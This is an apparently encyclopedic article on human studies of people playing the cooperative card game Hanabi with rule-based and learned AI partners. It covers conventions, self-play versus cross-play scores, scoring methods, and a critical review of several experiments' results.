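# Human studies of people playing Hanabi with AI teammates

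## Hanabi, its computer players and how a partnership is measured

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza published it in 2010, and in 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, the German award for the best board game of the year. The players share one score. They may not talk about the cards, so they communicate through a limited supply of hints of a fixed form and through the cards they choose to play or discard.

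Researchers use Hanabi to study computers as teammates because a program needs a partner to play it. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test problem for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* because good play depends on working out why a partner made a move. A few researchers had already paired people with programs, beginning in 2017, and more have done so since. They have recorded the pairs' scores, asked people how much they trusted the program, and examined game records to see where one partner misread the other. The results do not always agree. A program that plays very well with a copy of itself can play very badly with an unfamiliar partner, and people may dislike a program they score well with.

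### The two-player game

Most of the studies with people use the two-player game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5 in each colour. Each player holds five cards, facing outwards. The players try to build one pile together in each colour, from the 1 up to the 5, so a perfect score is 25, one point for each card placed. They start with eight hint tokens and three lives.

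On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A played card joins its colour's pile if it is the next one the pile needs. Otherwise the play is a misplay, and the team loses the card and a life. Discarding a card face up wins back one hint token, and is allowed only when the team has fewer than eight. A hint spends a token and points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. It must point out at least one card, and it also gives information about the others, since a player who learns that the second card is red also learns that the other four are not. After a play or a discard, the player draws a new card. The game ends when all five piles are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one last turn.

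Fully identifying a card can take two hints, one for colour and one for number, so 25 cards might need as many as 50. Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team aiming for all 25 cards can give at most 29. When the deck runs out, the players still hold ten cards, and they can play at most two of these because each has only one turn left. At least 23 of the other 40 cards must therefore already be on the piles, which leaves at most 17 discards. Those discards return up to 17 hint tokens, the team starts with eight, and completed piles return four more (the fifth pile ends the game), for a total of 29. One hint can cover several cards, but good players still have to get more out of a hint than its literal content.

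### Conventions

They do it by convention, in roughly the sense the philosopher David Lewis gave the word. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) restates his definition as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem that has several possible solutions.

Suppose that on the first turn Ben tells Ana that one of her cards is red. No cards have been played yet, so she can play it successfully only if it is a 1. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if Ana goes by the literal hint and ignores the cards she can see, playing the red card succeeds 30% of the time. (If she can see a red 1 in Ben's hand, the chance drops to two in nine, about 22%. An exact calculation would also account for every other visible card and past hint.) But if Ben only ever hints at cards that can be played immediately, the red card must be a 1, and playing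 it always succeeds. The chance rises from 30% to 100% only because of what Ana knows, or guesses, about Ben's habits.

People seem to guess why a partner gave a hint without being taught to. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners start pointing out playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards they have only half identified, since their partner would have little reason to mention them otherwise. Experienced players use much more elaborate signals. In one convention used by FireFlower, a program with human-style rules, a player discards a card that both players know to be playable, to signal that the partner holds a copy of it. A partner who does not know the convention would see this as a blunder.

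Two players with different habits can misread each other's hints. Among the programs that Bard and colleagues trained, one used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard their fourth card, and another used them to show which card to play. Suppose Ben has the first habit and Ana the second. Ben hints red to tell Ana that she can probably discard her fourth card. Ana plays her red card instead, and if Ben's hint was unrelated to that card's number, she loses a life seven times in ten. On her turn, Ana hints red because she wants Ben to play his red 1. He discards his fourth card, which might be the only 5 of its colour, and keeps the red 1. Both players have been consistent, and the rules don't favour either reading.

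Partners can also be mismatched in simpler ways. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes two trained partners, Rank Bot and Color Bot. Rank Bot tends to hint the number of a playable card, and its partner will often play the card safely without knowing its colour. Color Bot mostly hints colours. The researchers had found it hard to get a colour-based player through ordinary training, so they added a reward of 0.25 points for each colour hint. A person used to Rank Bot might well wait for a number hint that Color Bot was unlikely to give.

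### Rule-based and learned agents

Computer players, or agents, come in two main kinds. Rule-based agents follow rules written by people. The rules can be very short. SimpleBot, for example, plays playable cards and hints about playable cards. O'Dwyer's much stronger SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, but hand-written rules need not resemble human play. HatBot, designed for five players, works out a recommended move for every other player, adds the recommendations using modular arithmetic and encodes the result in its choice of hint. Bard and colleagues think people could learn this scheme but would hardly find it intuitive.

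A learned agent is trained to choose its moves, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a huge number of simulated games and adjusts itself towards the moves that lead to higher scores. Bard and colleagues trained one family of agents, ACHA, for 20 billion steps, using up to an estimated 100 years of processor time. People could not play that many games, so the program plays with a copy of itself, which is called self-play.

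Self-play also produces the private signals. The program plays with a copy of itself, so both players learn the same meaning for a hint, and that meaning is kept if it raises their score. Training doesn't push the pair towards signals that an outsider could guess. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives the example of a rule that hinting red means "play the second card", which disregards what the hint literally conveys. Because the colours are interchangeable, the same rule with blue in place of red would have scored just as well. Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a convention that ties meanings to particular colours can have many equally good versions, and which one a training run ends up with is more or less an accident.

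Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score the full point. Agents trained separately usually settle on different levers, so they match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that unfamiliar partners could both single out, but agents trained by self-play never choose it. Other-Play is a training method that steers agents towards such choices.

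In the full game, Bard and colleagues paired their ten best two-player ACHA agents with one another. Each scored 20 or more with its own copy, but some scored essentially zero with every other agent. By contrast, the paper's Rainbow agents were nearly alike from one training run to the next, and mostly used number hints to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. The researchers speculate that this is partly because Rainbow's very short memory rules out most of the more elaborate signals. Agents like these would understand one another, but a person playing with them would still have to discover what the hints meant.

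### Scores with three kinds of partner

An agent's score means little unless we know who its partner was. V(a, b) is the average score of players a and b over many games. An agent's self-play score is V(a, a), its average with a copy of itself. Its cross-play score is V(a, b), where b is an agent it did not train with. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cross-play. In intra-algorithm cross-play, b comes from an independent run of the same training method. In inter-algorithm cross-play, b comes from a different method, and the result depends on which other agents are in the pool. A rule-based agent that exists in only one version has no intra-algorithm score. The human-play score is V(a, h), where h is a person.

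An agent's self-play and cross-play scores can differ greatly. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, a 2021 paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, includes a table of published results in which a learned agent called SAD scores 24.0 points in self-play and 3.0 in cross-play. Test conditions varied across those results, so small differences in the table deserve little weight, but a 21-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

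Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with a new partner without practice games, and the usual evidence for it is a high cross-play score. However, Hu and colleagues define the setting so that the unknown partner has also been designed to cooperate with strangers. People have not been designed this way, and they often bring habits from playing Hanabi with others. Studies with human players are therefore needed to test whether cross-play scores predict how well a program plays with people.

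Researchers can compare AI agents with human pairs using downloadable game records from hanab.live, a public website where people play Hanabi. Its community publishes a written system of conventions, so players who have studied it can read one another's hints without having played together before. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points for human pairs on the site, and a best score of 15 for any rule-based agent with human partners up to then. The comparison is loose. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, caution that hanab.live games are not a sample of casual play and probably rely on conventions more than most games do. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts any average of the remaining games.

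Hanabi scores can also mislead because researchers calculate them in two ways. Strict scoring follows the published rules, under which a team that loses its third life gets 0, however many cards it has placed. Partial scoring, which many researchers use, counts the cards already on the piles. An agent that always finishes safely with 15 points averages 15 under both methods. An agent that always places 20 cards but loses its third life in half its games averages 20 under partial scoring and 10 under strict scoring, so the two methods rank these agents in opposite order. Bard and colleagues found that the choice may matter little in self-play, where partners do not misread each other, but matters considerably when strangers play together, which is the case in games between people and programs.

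### Ratings and study designs

Partners share a single score, which cannot show what one thought of the other, so the studies use questionnaires. These consist mostly of Likert items, which are statements that participants rate on a fixed scale, in these studies usually from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Some studies also ask participants to choose directly between two partners on the same kind of scale, with one partner at each end and no preference at 4.

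The items are meant to measure qualities such as trust, legibility and predictability. The 2021 paper uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Legibility is how well a partner's moves reveal its intentions, and a typical item is "I understand the agent's intentions". Predictability is how well the moves match what one expected. A Hanabi partner that discards its oldest card on every turn is perfectly predictable but useless. A move can also be legible without being predictable, as when a clever hint surprises a player but becomes clear a moment later. The 2021 study measures predictability with the statement that the agent is "not a reliable teammate", whereas the 2025 study uses a question about whether the bot is predictable, and a person could reasonably answer the two quite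 differently.

What people have heard about a partner can affect how they rate it, so several studies hide its identity. In a single-blind test, the experimenters know which agent each participant is playing with, but the participants do not. Participants in the 2025 study knew their partners only as the "first bot" and the "second bot". They still knew that both were programs, so this blinding removes prejudice for or against a particular type of agent but does not change any feelings about computers in general.

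People also differ in skill and in how generously they fill in questionnaires. One remedy is a within-subjects design, in which each participant plays with several partners and researchers compare the partners within the same person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used this design in a Hanabi experiment where 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The drawback is that the order of partners can affect the results. Participants improve with practice or get tired, and a partner who comes second may look good merely because the person has learned the game. Experimenters deal with this by counterbalancing, so that half the participants meet agent A first and half meet agent B first, or by randomizing the order for each person. The 2025 study randomized the order and also excluded the first of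 the four games with each agent from the analysis.

The shuffle is harder to control, because some decks make 25 points impossible whatever the players do, and most participants play only a few games with each partner. An experimenter can give everyone the same few decks, which makes the comparison fairer but covers few of the situations the game can produce. Shuffling a new deck for each game covers more situations but makes the averages noisier.

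## Online experiments with rule-based partners that reason about intentions

Two early online experiments paired people with rule-based programs to test whether a partner's way of hinting affects how well people do. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, analysed 1,211 games that 224 people played with three such programs. Liang, Proft, Andersen and Knepper (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, compared two programs and asked people whether they thought their partner was human. Both teams took their idea of a good hint from the philosopher Paul Grice.

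### Hints as implicature

Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation presume that the other is cooperating. He set out four maxims they expect each other to follow: say only what you have reason to believe (quality), say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear and unambiguous (manner). Often a remark follows these maxims only if the speaker means more than the literal words. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be useless if the garage were shut, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open. Grice called this extra content a conversational implicature. To keep seeing the speaker as cooperative, the listener has to assume the speaker believes it, and the speaker can expect the listener to work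 this out.

Hanabi's rules forbid false hints, so the maxims of relation and manner matter most. If Ben tells Ana on the first turn that one of her cards is red, she can assume the hint is relevant and infer that she can probably play the card. This inference is an implicature. Ana and Ben don't need to agree on it beforehand, as they would with a private signal, because she can work it out from the state of the game and the assumption that Ben wants to help. That makes implicature attractive for a program that will play with strangers.

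### Outer, Intentional and Full

Eger and colleagues started from an agent that Hirotaka Osawa published in 2015, which they call Outer, and wrote two of their own, Intentional and Full. All three agents consider actions in the same order. They play a card if they are certain it is playable. Otherwise, they discard a card they are certain is useless. If there is none, they look for a hint to give, and as a last resort they discard another card.

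Fukushima and colleagues describe how Outer fills in the last two steps, based on the agents' public code. Outer looks for a playable card in the partner's hand whose colour or number it has not yet named, and names one of these at random. If there is no such card, it gives some missing fact about a random card. When it discards as a last resort, it also picks the card at random. The hints about random cards are true, and they help a partner who, like Outer, plays only cards that are certain to be playable. Eger and colleagues expected people to misinterpret these hints. For example, someone told that four of their cards are red will probably conclude that one of them is playable, even when none are.

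Intentional chooses its hints in three steps.

1. It decides what it wants the person to do with each of their cards: play it if it is playable now, discard it if it is useless, discard it if they like when another copy remains, and otherwise keep it.
2. For each possible colour and number hint, it works out what the person would then know and predicts what they would do. It assumes that people act only on the cards a hint points out. They play such a card if it could be playable given all they know, discard it if it could not be playable but could be expendable, and otherwise keep it.
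3. It rejects any hint that would lead the person to play the wrong card, or to discard a card that they should play or keep. Each remaining hint earns 3 points for every play the agent wants, 2 for every discard of a useless card and 1 for every discard of an expendable one. The agent gives the hint with the highest total, if that total is above zero.

Suppose that at the start of a game Ana holds the red 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the green 1. If Intentional hinted red, Ana would see that each of the four cards could be the red 1, so the agent predicts that she would play one of them and rejects the hint. Hinting green or 1 earns 3 points, and hinting 2, 3 or 4 earns 1 point. The published procedure tries colours first and changes its choice only for a higher total, so it chooses green.

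Outer would also point to the green 1 in this hand, but the two agents act differently when Ana has nothing to play. If the green 1 were a blue 3, Outer would pick a random card and might well tell Ana about her four reds. She would then play one of them, and the team would lose a life. Intentional would reject red and blue and hint 3, for 2 points, because nobody can play a 3 yet and both of Ana's are expendable.

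The scoring also awards nothing for keeping a card, so Intentional never gives a hint just to warn a partner against discarding a 5, though discarding a 5 always loses the team a point. When it discards as a last resort, Intentional chooses more carefully than Outer. It estimates how many points the team would lose by discarding each card, counting a hint token as half a point, and discards the card with the smallest estimated loss.

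Intentional uses this reasoning only to give hints. It takes the hints it receives literally and waits until it is certain of a card. Full chooses hints in the same way, but also applies the prediction rule to its own hand, assuming that the person hints as it does. If it learns that two of its cards are red and either could be playable, it plays the leftmost. If it learns early on that it holds a 5, it keeps the card, since a 5 can't be playable or expendable yet.

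Before the experiment with people, Eger and colleagues simulated 10,000 games for each pairing of agents, using the same set of shuffles for every pairing. In self-play, Outer averaged 12.8 points, Intentional 12.6 and Full 17.1. Two Intentional agents tend to stall, because each gives hints that call for an inference and neither makes inferences. Full averaged 14.6 with Intentional but only 6.9 with Outer, because it interpreted Outer's random hints as instructions. If people interpret hints more as Full does than as Outer does, Outer should be a bad partner for them, even though it scores about as well as Intentional in self-play.

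### The 2017 experiment

Eger and colleagues recruited people through social media, the website BoardGameGeek and the Reddit forum r/boardgames. Participants played in a browser. For the first game, each person was randomly assigned one of the three agents, with no description of it, and one of five fixed shuffles. After a short survey, people could play as many more games as they liked, each with a new shuffle and a new random agent. In the first game, 79 people played with Outer, 73 with Intentional and 72 with Full. These counts include only people who finished a game, so their similarity suggests that people did not abandon any one agent much more often than the others.

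In the first games, Intentional did better than Outer (p < 0.0001, corrected for multiple comparisons). The choice of agent still mattered when the researchers controlled for age, experience and the deck. Full did worse than Intentional (p = 0.0295) and better than Outer, though its advantage over Outer was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.0715). The most common scores with Full were slightly higher than with Intentional, but many more people did badly with Full, as one would expect of an agent that acts on a guess about what a person's hint means.

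Over all 1,211 games, Full did better than Outer (p < 0.0001) but no longer differed significantly from Intentional. As people played more games, their results improved slightly with Full and got worse with Outer. The researchers suggest that people came to expect purposeful hints and then met an agent that did not give them. The changes may also partly reflect who kept playing, since the people who stayed for many games were not a random selection of those who played one. The researchers also mention no adjustment for the many games that came from the same person.

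The public record has since grown to 2,040 games by 228 people, but two of them made 53% of all the human plays, and the median participant played two games. The first games avoid this imbalance because everyone has exactly one, but they use only five shuffles, with about 15 people for each combination of agent and shuffle. The later games use fresh shuffles, but the number of games per person is very unequal. Intentional beats Outer in both sets, so that result does not depend on either weakness. Full's lead over Outer is firm only in the later games, where a few people contribute much of the data.

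Intentional's lead over Outer seems to come from its hints. The two agents also discard differently, and a random discard can throw away a card that the team needs, but a poor discard does not make a person misplay. According to Fukushima and colleagues, 34% of people's plays failed with Outer, against 18% with Intentional and 14% with Full. Outer itself failed only one of its 2,633 plays, so people lost almost all the lives in its games.

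The sample limits how far the results apply to people in general. Of the 224 participants, 152 called themselves gamers and 14 did not, while most of the others skipped the question. Two thirds played board or card games very often. Eger and colleagues do not count this as a limitation, since they wanted to know how well an agent plays with people who already know the rules. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves open how much of the effect would remain among people who are still struggling with the game and might not yet consider why a partner gave a particular hint.

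### How lost games affect the scores

Eger and colleagues used partial scoring because earlier papers on Hanabi programs had done so. In their 2,040 public games, Fukushima and colleagues find a mean of 12.1 points under partial scoring and 7.2 under strict scoring, with 57.4% of games ending on the third misplay. These figures imply that games without a third misplay averaged about 17 points, while those that ended on one averaged between eight and nine cards on the piles, so the overall mean of 12.1 describes neither group well.

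The table gives the strict averages by agent, next to the partial averages that each agent reached with a copy of itself in simulation.

| Agent | Chooses a hint by | Reads a hint | Self-play score (partial) | Human-play score (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | the facts the partner lacks | literally | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Intentional | the action it should prompt | literally | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Full | the action it should prompt | as an instruction | 17.1 | 7.2 |

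Self-play scores would have been a poor guide to how the agents ranked with people. Full is the best of the three when paired with its own copy and Intentional is the worst, but with people Intentional leads by almost five points under strict scoring. Full loses points by guessing. About 15% of its own plays in these games were misplays, while Intentional made three misplays in nearly 5,000 plays. Partial scoring hides much of this loss. The strict averages count every game equally, so the few people who played most have too much influence on them.

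The experiments by Eger and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues both used partial scoring, so their scores can't be compared directly with the strict averages common in work on learned agents. The same caveat applies to the 15 points that a 2021 paper gave as the best result so far for a rule-based agent with people. Based on their own experience as players, Eger and colleagues offer a benchmark of 15 to 20 points for a first game between two people who have not played together.

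The browser interface let players discard when all eight hint tokens were available, which the rules forbid. This could favour Intentional and Full. Fukushima and colleagues count 1,375 such discards in 460 of the public games, 825 of them by Intentional and Full and one by Outer. Under the proper rules, an agent that has eight tokens and rejects every available hint would have to give one of those hints or play an uncertain card. Discarding let Intentional and Full avoid giving the kind of hint that people misread, but the effect is probably small because there was fewer than one such discard per game on average.

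### What participants thought of the agents

Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba give the wording of their survey on the page that accompanies the data. People chose from five answers to rate how often the agent's actions were goal-directed (from never to always), how well it played, and how much they enjoyed playing with it. People who found the agent more goal-directed also tended to enjoy it more (Kendall's τ = 0.45) and to think it more skilful (τ = 0.52). If there are no ties, a τ of 0.45 means that in about 72% of pairs of people, the person who gave the higher rating on one question also gave the higher rating on the other.

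The researchers take these correlations as evidence that people prefer agents that act intentionally. But participants saw their final score before they answered, which weakens the inference. Someone who had just reached 20 points may well have rated the partner as more purposeful, more skilled and better company, while losing all three lives may have lowered those ratings.

The comparison of enjoyment is weaker still. Among people who scored between 13 and 18, 10 of 14 with Full rated their enjoyment at 3 or higher, against 7 of 33 with Intentional (p = 0.083). A rating of 3 meant "I neither liked nor disliked playing with this AI", so the count treats indifference as enjoyment. The other 26 people with Intentional disliked it, although their scores were middling and people did best on average with this agent. Eger and colleagues suggest that people get frustrated with the simpler agent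 when they fall just short of a high score, but say that more data would be needed. The groups are small, and the agent influences which games end up between 13 and 18 points, so the two groups may have played quite different kinds of games.

### Mistaking the program for a person

In a study by Liang and colleagues, participants played with one of two programs and judged whether their partner was human. One program chose its hints by implicature, and the baseline program used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) classes the implicature agent, like the agents in the 2017 experiment, as a rule-based design that draws on Grice's maxims.

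The two principles can favor different hints, as they do for Ana's hand of four reds and a green 1. If we treat her cards separately and ignore the cards she can see, her uncertainty about the whole hand starts at about 23 bits. Taken literally, a red hint reduces it to about 13 bits and a green hint only to about 19. An agent that minimizes the partner's uncertainty would therefore say red, which would probably lose the team a life. An agent that considers how Ana will interpret the hint would say green.

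Fukushima and colleagues report that, of the 246 people who completed the survey, 41% of those who played with the implicature agent judged their partner to be human, against 24% of those who played with the baseline. If the surveys divided about evenly between the two agents, this 17-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 or 12 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. The figures also leave out people who gave up on a baffling partner before finishing the survey, which would probably make the baseline look more human than it was.

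Since both partners were programs, every answer of "human" was a mistake, and most people avoided it even with the implicature agent. Interpreting the 41% requires knowing how often people say "human" about a real person they meet through the same interface. If that share were 60%, the agent would be called human about two-thirds as often as a real person, but if it were 95%, the agent would still be easy to tell apart. Participants' expectations also affect their answers. Those in the 2017 experiment could not have given comparable answers because their survey called the partner "this AI" from the start.

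A partner can seem human for reasons that have little to do with how good a partner it is. HatBot's encoded hints would immediately reveal it as a program, no matter how many points they earned, and a program that occasionally forgot a hint might pass for a person more easily. Asking people whether a partner seems human does, however, test whether its hints make sense to someone who has never played with it. The 2017 question about goal-directed actions is similar in this respect, but the question about seeming human has the advantage that people do not have to judge how well the partner played.

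## Trials of learned partners run by their developers

Programmers wrote the reasoning of the 2017 and 2019 agents by hand. A learned agent gets its habits from training, and its developers may not know whether people can follow them until someone plays with it. Between 2020 and 2023, developers published four trials of people playing with learned agents, all of which mainly compare scores. Hengyuan Hu was the first author of three, and the fourth came from a contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

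### Shuffling the colours

Other-Play differs from self-play only in that the two copies of the agent see the colours under different random names in each training game, so a card that looks red to one copy may look blue to the other. Hu and colleagues describe this as changing the objective from maximising V(a, a) for an agent a to maximising the average of V(a, φ(a)), where φ(a) is the same agent with its colours renamed at random.

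In the earlier example of a private rule, a red hint means "play your second card". When one copy now gives what it sees as a red hint, the other copy sees red only one time in five. Otherwise it sees a colour that means something else to it or nothing at all. The hint still identifies the same cards, so anything that follows from its literal content still holds, but the private rule usually fails and stops earning points. The shuffle leaves numbers unchanged, because the piles must run from 1 to 5 and swapping a 1 with a 4 would change the game.

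Hu and colleagues prove that if designers cannot agree beforehand on what the labels mean, Other-Play is the best method they can all adopt, and no designer gains by being the only one to switch. The proof assumes that the colours carry no shared meaning and that the partner's designer is also preparing an agent to play with strangers, so it does not guarantee how well Other-Play agents will play with people.

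The shuffle also leaves some arbitrary rules intact. Hu and colleagues found a trained agent that had learned to read any colour hint as "play your newest card", a rule that stays the same when the colours are renamed. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Other-Play training more usually produces a player like Rank Bot, which relies on number hints.

Other-Play improved cross-play scores in simulation. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired agents trained with the same method. SAD averaged 2.5 points in cross-play, and SAD with Other-Play averaged 15.3. SAD with an extra training task, in which the agent predicts which of its own cards are playable or safe to discard, averaged 17.7, and adding Other-Play raised this to 22.1. All four methods scored about 24 in self-play, so Other-Play barely affected those scores.

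### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a SAD agent that two of the researchers had trained by self-play for an earlier paper. The researchers told participants nothing about either agent beforehand and alternated which one came first. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent (standard error 1.23) and 9.15 with the self-play agent (standard error 1.18). They lost 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent because of a third misplay.

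Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, which gives 20 comparisons. Other-Play scored higher in 15 of them, lower in three and the same in two. The researchers report p = 0.004 from an exact binomial test, which is the one-sided value with the two ties dropped. Counting the ties against Other-Play would give about 0.02. A later description of the trial mentions only two decks, but the 40 games and 20 comparisons by deck imply that there were 20 decks.

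These are partial scores. Strict scoring would lower both averages and Other-Play would still lead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the scoring. People finished only three games with the self-play agent, so its strict average is at most 3.75. They scored 315 points in their 20 games with Other-Play, including at most 24 in each of the nine they lost, so its strict average is between about 5 and 13.75.

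The self-play agent averaged 21.0 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random start of their training. That is close to the 22.1 that Other-Play agents averaged with one another, although the Other-Play agents also differed in network design, which makes cross-play harder. With people, the gap of about a point grew to 6.6 points. Hu and colleagues found the same problem in agents they trained in groups. Agents from separate groups scored about 20 together, mainly because they seldom used colour hints, but the researchers found them hard to play with.

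Hu and colleagues cite a score of about 15 for the 2017 rule-based agent, which is within one standard error of Other-Play's 15.75. The two scores also come from different participants. The trial supports Other-Play over ordinary self-play, but it does not show that a learned agent is a better partner than a program with hand-written rules.

### A partner trained with a copy of one player

Other-Play uses no record of how people play. Another approach models people and trains a partner for that model. Behavioural cloning builds the model by training a program on recorded games to predict the move a person made in each situation. Reinforcement learning can then search for a best response, an agent that scores as highly as possible with the model.

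In 2021 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory challenged its staff to build agents that would play well with people they had never met. Seven agents took part: an agent listed as SAD "off-belief", Rainbow, FireFlower and four from the laboratory. Nicholas Kantack won with Cyclone, which he describes in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*.

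Cyclone is partly rule-based. For each possible move, it estimates 12 quantities, such as the chance of playing a playable card or of discarding a card the team can spare. It multiplies each quantity by a weight, adds the results and makes the move with the highest total. If the weights were 1 for a successful play and 0.1 for a safe discard, a card that is certainly safe to discard and has a 50% chance of being playable would score 0.5 as a play and 0.1 as a discard. With only these two weights, Cyclone would play it. The list of quantities came from discussions with intermediate players, and Cyclone learned the weights in training.

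Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and adjusted the program's weights until it agreed with him as often as possible. The resulting clone chose the same move as he did 64.2% of the time. He then looked for the weights that scored highest with this clone as the partner, and entered that version in the contest. Johns Hopkins APL (2022) describes Cyclone as having learned by playing with copies of human players, but according to the paper, Kantack was the only player copied.

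The contest version gives a weight of 0.55 to discarding a card that the team can spare, against 0.1 for the clone. Kantack suggests that the program judges discards better than a person does, so the pair gains if the program does more of the discarding. People often hint at a single card to mean that it is playable. The contest version has a large penalty for singling out an unplayable card, whereas the clone has none. Yet the contest version gives less weight than the clone to playing a card that its partner has singled out, which allows for a partner who uses such hints more loosely.

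In the contest, 21 people played two games with each agent, and the agents had anonymous names such as "Agent A". Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about four more than the off-belief agent, which Kantack treats as the previous best. He gives 95% confidence intervals but no significance test, and doesn't state whether the scoring was strict or partial. This design should produce 42 games per agent, but the results caption gives at least 49, and Kantack doesn't explain the difference. Cyclone's average was the highest of seven, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be an overestimate, so Cyclone would probably score slightly lower if the contest were repeated.

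The paper's stronger claim is that Cyclone may be a better partner than another person. The evidence is an earlier test in which two people averaged 17 points together and more than 20 with Cyclone. Two players are too few to support the claim, and the 21 strangers in the contest averaged 16.5 with Cyclone, no better than the two people scored together.

Decisions by one person, 376 in all, were enough to train Cyclone to work reasonably well with people who had no part in its training. Some of its habits might still annoy them. Once 29 cards remain in the deck, Cyclone treats a 5 as expendable if nobody has played the 1 of its colour. This raised the average score in training, but people who protect their 5s could easily see it as a blunder.

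### Three steps from human games to a partner

Copying a wider range of players takes many more games. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, in which people averaged 15.9 points. The clone predicted 64% of the moves in games outside its training data, and scored 19.7 when paired with a copy of itself. It outscored the people it copied partly because it always made the move it predicted as most likely, which leaves out many occasional mistakes.

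A plain best response to such a clone does not learn to play with strong players, because the clone is a poor substitute for them. It can also learn odd moves that the clone happens to answer well but that would baffle a person. The researchers tried to fix both problems in three steps.

1. They built a better model of people by combining the clone with search, which estimates the value of a move by simulating how the game might continue. The chance of choosing a move is proportional to c × exp(Q/λ), where c is the clone's probability for the move, Q is the score that the search expects and λ controls how closely the model stays to human play. They generated 250,000 games by simulated players with different values of λ, and trained a new model on them.
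2. They used reinforcement learning to train a partner for these simulated players. The training gave a small bonus to moves that the original clone considered likely, so that when two moves were about equally good the agent would tend to choose the more human one.
3. During real games, the agent simulates about 5,000 continuations before each move. It keeps close to its trained habits unless another move looks much better. This is meant to prevent disastrous moves in situations that never came up in training.

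For example, suppose the clone gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, but the search estimates that B will earn two more points. With λ at 10, the model chooses A about 77% of the time, much as the clone would. With λ at 1, it chooses B about 65% of the time. Varying λ produces players ranging from ordinary to very strong, and even the very strong ones make moves that look fairly human. The simulated players averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points in self-play, depending on λ.

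For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to the original clone without any of these refinements.

### Mixed players and human experts

In the first of two experiments, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with the new agent, one with the simpler agent and one with a human expert, in random order and with strict scoring. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The researchers gave every player a random username and disabled chat. They made the programs wait longer when several moves looked equally good, which helped to disguise them as human players.

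Participants rated their own skill, and the table gives their average score with each partner.

| Participant's level | People | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

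Hu and colleagues conclude that the new agent outperforms human experts as a partner for a diverse group. Its advantage is 2.6 points, but the two averages have standard errors of 1.3 and 1.5, and the paper doesn't test the difference. If the two sets of games were independent, the gap would be less than 1.5 times its standard error. The clearer pattern is that beginners and intermediate players did much better with either program than with an expert, while experts did best with one another. The researchers think experts are predictable to one another because many follow the same published conventions. They also mention that advanced players often prefer other versions of the game and mostly play with people they know.

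The experiment did not show a clear difference between the two programs. Over all 56 games, the new agent earned 25 more points than the simpler one, and 20 of those came from the two newcomers. Their average of 10 and its standard error imply that one scored 20 and the other 0, so a single game accounts for most of the difference. Beginners and intermediate players scored slightly lower with the new agent.

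Only the experts in the table seem to gain from the three steps, and the researchers tested this in a second experiment. Experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games each, this time knowing which one they were playing with, and earned $0.60 per point. The new agent averaged 22.2 points over 113 games and the simpler one 21.2 over 111. The experts reached a perfect score in 32% of games with the new agent and 23% with the simpler one. The reported p-values are 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games.

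Neither result reaches the usual 0.05 level. These p-values match the published standard errors if the tests are one-sided and treat every game as independent. A two-sided test would give about 0.19 for the average score and 0.11 for perfect games. The same people played many of the games, so the games were not independent, and the paper doesn't adjust for this. The new agent may well be slightly better with experts, but these games are weak evidence for it.

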